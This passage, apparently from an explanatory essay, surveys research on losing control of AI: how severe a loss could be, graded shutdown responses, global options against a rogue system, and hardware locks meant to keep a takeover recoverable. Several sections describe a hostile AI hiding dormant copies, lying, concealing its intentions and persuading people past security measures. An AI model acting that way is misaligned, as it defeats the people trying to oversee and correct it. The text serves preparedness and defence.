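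Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to establish how severe a loss researchers have in mind. For their *Loss of Control Playbook* they reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 gave enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage, which ranged from about $30 billion to $550 trillion. They propose three degrees:

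- **Deviation** does limited harm that people can easily contain. Its upper boundary is about $1.4 billion of damage, based on the level at which US officials counted a cyberattack on data as a national event.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

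Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. The attack on Hugging Face would count as a deviation.

These counts show what researchers have described in detail, which may differ from what is likely. Stix and colleagues used one estimate of economic damage to measure both how severe a loss of control would be and how long it would last, so their graph cannot distinguish a brief, expensive disaster from one that does little damage but never ends, such as a rogue program that remains a nuisance. They left out human disempowerment because its effects are too uncertain, so the graph does not cover terminal harms that people survive.

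### Containing a system and then removing it

Gruetzemacher plans responses only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly, since no response can help where control cannot be regained. These losses are either accidental or adversarial. In an accidental loss, no system is trying to take control. For example, many AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow, or a society might depend on AI so heavily that its people cannot agree to switch it off. In an adversarial loss, a system deliberately works against the people trying to stop it.

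Accidental and adversarial losses of control call for different responses. Circuit breakers, like those that shut down a nuclear reactor when it leaves its safe range, suit accidents. They act automatically, and people can reset them quickly because a runaway interaction usually stops once the systems are disconnected. An adversary could adapt to a circuit breaker or wait for the reset, so Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe steps, each of which people authorise deliberately and maintain until they have verified that the threat is over.

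The scheme has three classes of response, according to how much infrastructure people have to restrict.

| Class | What people restrict | Response to an adversary | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Important computing and communications networks | Network and computing shutdowns, coordinated between countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators |
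| 2 | Critical infrastructure, including power and production | Shutdown despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

A Class 2 shutdown could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would use it only if humanity were about to be disempowered, and generally opposes automatic triggers for it because a false alarm would cause a catastrophe.

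Gruetzemacher suggests that a class of response is justified when the incident's damage is roughly as large as the damage the response would do. That rule is risky if it counts only damage that has already happened. A system preparing to take control might do very little visible damage until nobody could stop it. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher instead compares the damage a shutdown would do with the threat, and the same comparison would make sense for Class 1.

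A rogue AI can recover after being contained. If a government cuts off the networks the AI depends on, dormant copies may survive undetected. These copies can start again when the government restores the networks, and they may have learned from the first attempt how people respond. Gruetzemacher therefore insists that people eliminate the threat before they relax containment. After an accident, this may only require switching off whatever was causing the systems to act together. If the AI is an adversary that hides or lies, people may never be sure they have eliminated it.

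Governments could replace the affected computers and network equipment, or keep some restrictions in place indefinitely, but Gruetzemacher thinks they would be unlikely to do this unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. A government under pressure to restore hospitals and payments would be tempted to accept weaker evidence that the AI was gone. It could regain control of its power stations and still face the possibility that the AI would return.

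### The tools that exist now

Governments are not ready to carry out such a scheme. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement on the best warning signs. Detection relies mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring. Containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. The missing thresholds lengthen R in the timing condition, because officials would have to decide during an incident whether it called for an emergency response.

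Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers an extreme case in which a dangerous system has spread around the world, or soon will, and the United States has to act quickly and alone. The paper assesses three options:

- Nuclear explosions high above the Earth could produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Nobody can predict how much equipment would survive, other nuclear powers might retaliate, and people would lose electricity and communications that they needed for their own defence.
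- A shutdown of the global internet might slow the system's spread. But the internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely, and the system would survive on the machines it had already reached.
- Specialised AI programs could compete with the rogue system for computing power, or hunt it down and delete it. They might have whole data centres at their disposal while the rogue system scavenged for machines. But a program free enough to defeat the rogue system might itself escape control.

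Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that countries need to coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing a loss of control is paramount. The specialised programs seem more promising than the other two options, but nobody has shown that they would work.

These conclusions apply to a system that is already almost everywhere. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and most forms of cooperation between countries. A system that has only just escaped may be much easier to stop. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which even a very capable system still depends on computers that people can identify. A response that needs weeks of negotiation would probably come too late.

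### Turning an impossible case into a costly one

Gruetzemacher's most important claim is that investing beforehand can change which losses of control are irreversible. The aim is to find and close off the ways a hostile AI could make itself unstoppable. A loss of control might still happen and do great damage, but people would still be able to end it.

One proposed measure would make robots stop working unless people regularly renewed the robots' authorisation with a cryptographic key, which the hardware would check. Another would let people shut down large power systems by hand, in a way software could not override, and require two people to be physically present to restart them. An AI trying to operate without people would then still need them to keep its machines running.

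The idea, which draws on other work at RAND, is that people don't have to outthink a superintelligence if they rely on limits that intelligence cannot remove. For example, a random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so even an extremely intelligent system could not guess it. The system would have to steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over, and those attempts could fail or expose the system. Gruetzemacher thinks this uncertainty could also deter a system from trying to take control.

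A second kind of investment would make shutdowns less harmful, for example through reserves of food and medicine or backup power. Officials would then be more willing to order a shutdown in time, and the threat of one would be more credible, though the investment would not directly weaken a hostile AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares think there would be nothing to manage after a loss of control. Gruetzemacher cites their book as an example of the assumption that has kept researchers from studying the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a much more intelligent opponent would win by some method people had not considered, much as a beginner at chess can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing how. An opponent that hid its intentions might never trigger the emergency plan. A system that was good enough at persuasion could get past security measures by convincing the people who control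 them.

Gruetzemacher's answer is incomplete because the locks help only if people have found every important route to an irreversible takeover. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the examples need much more technical work and that many measures may have little effect unless countries adopt them worldwide. A system might be able to survive on one unprotected power grid. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest for a system far beyond human ability. Developers may first build systems that are dangerous but can still make mistakes, and a lock might determine whether a takeover by one of those becomes irreversible.

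Hardening infrastructure would also help against an obedient AI with a dangerous owner. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post about RAND's work, points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence would protect people from a criminal, hostile state or company that used one to seize power. Solving alignment would not, because an aligned system might carry out its owner's plan. But hardening may also lead developers to take less care to avoid losing control, if they believe they could regain it.

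### Why recovery may get harder with time

A society that has only begun to use AI can switch it off with modest disruption, because people still know how to do the work. This becomes harder as companies close the departments that AI replaced, experienced staff retire and new staff never learn the old methods. Chin and colleagues add that an organisation that has spent heavily on a system may be unwilling to replace it even when its goals have changed. Gruetzemacher calls the extreme form slow capture, a concept close to gradual disempowerment. In slow capture, years of dependence erode people's skills and means of oversight until they lose control without any attack.

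Dependence also makes it harder to respond to a hostile system. Let K be the cost of a shutdown, L the loss if people never regain control, and q the chance that the incident will end that way without a shutdown. If a shutdown would certainly work, it is worthwhile when

q × L > K.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 1,000. If a shutdown would do 10 units of harm, officials should order it once they think the chance of permanent loss is above 1 per cent. If hospitals, banks and food suppliers all run on AI ten years later, and a shutdown would do 300 units of harm, the threshold rises to 30 per cent. If reserves and backup systems cut the harm to 100, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. If a shutdown works only half the time, as Vermeer's doubts suggest it might, each threshold doubles.

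Dependence on AI makes a shutdown more disruptive, so officials may want stronger evidence before ordering one. Getting that evidence usually takes longer, and a hostile system may use the time to spread, so the shutdown can come too late. This could happen over several years without any single decision that people would recognise as irreversible.

Industry concentration adds to the problem. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies held 88 per cent of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software. If one of them had to withdraw its models in an emergency, a large part of the economy would lose them at once, and the other suppliers might be unable to replace them quickly.

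Stix and colleagues expect this dependence to grow as economic and military competition pushes people to relax their limits on what AI systems may do and where they may be used. They think society will eventually reach what they call a state of vulnerability, in which an AI system has, or could obtain, everything it needs to cause a loss of control if it malfunctions. The malfunction might be misalignment or an ordinary fault, which could occur even if researchers had solved alignment. Because nobody can guarantee that no such fault will ever happen, they think society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever.

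Stix and colleagues' conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of losing control is 2 per cent every year, the cumulative chance is about 51 per cent over 35 years and 87 per cent over a century. If it starts at 2 per cent but halves every year because people keep improving their safeguards, the cumulative chance never reaches 4 per cent. Stix and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the risk would fall steadily, since each new model, use or permission can raise it again, but they don't rule it out.

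Most faults are harmless. In one example from Stix and colleagues, an older language model explained the word "distribute" when someone asked it about an unrelated, very rare string of characters. The loss of control they call very likely also includes the bounded kind, which people can contain. Their argument is therefore a good reason to prepare for an emergency, but it doesn't establish that a terminal harm is likely. They recommend staying out of the state of vulnerability if possible. If society does enter it, they would try to prevent a loss of control indefinitely with testing, monitoring, limits on what AI systems can do, and emergency plans that people can carry out easily.

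### Choosing what to prepare

Chin and colleagues use the *Titanic* to show how a loss can spread from one level to the next. If the iceberg had opened four of the ship's watertight compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments, but the ship would have stayed afloat. It opened five, and the ship sank. Even then, the passengers would probably have survived with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, but the ship carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

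Recovering from a loss of control over AI would depend on earlier preparation, just as the number of lifeboats on a ship has to be decided before it sails. While they still had control, people would have to install manual power switches, stock food reserves, agree on who may order a shutdown and practise carrying one out. Anyone who expects society to recover therefore has a reason to spend money on a harm that has not happened yet, as advocates of prevention do.

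How to divide spending between prevention and recovery remains in dispute. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no recovery plan would work against superintelligence, most of the effort should go into not building it. If Gruetzemacher is right, some of the money should go into keeping the worst cases recoverable, which legislatures may also be more willing to approve than a pause. Many measures help in either case, such as strict limits on what each AI system can access, which make a loss of control both less likely and easier to contain.

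Like climate adaptation, recovery planning gives much of its benefit to whoever pays for it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) predicts that damaging AI accidents will become a normal part of life, and argues that countries which handle them well could overtake countries that adopted AI first. Suppose two countries each gain 100 a year from AI. The first starts immediately and loses 40 a year to accidents, while the second starts two years later and loses 20 a year. The second catches up eight years after the first started and then moves ahead.

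Jackson's argument gives governments a selfish reason to prepare for ordinary accidents, but defences against accidents would not necessarily stop an adversary. Gruetzemacher warns legislators not to design these measures with only human attackers in mind, since what stops criminals may not stop an AI.

Organisations can adopt AI in ways that make recovery easier. Chin and colleagues advise giving AI systems responsibility gradually, withdrawing it when a system does worse than what it replaced, and keeping a fallback in case people have to stop using AI altogether. A hospital could run one ward without AI for a day each month to find out whether staff could still work that way. This would reduce efficiency somewhat, so a hospital that skipped the exercise would look better run until it had to work without AI.
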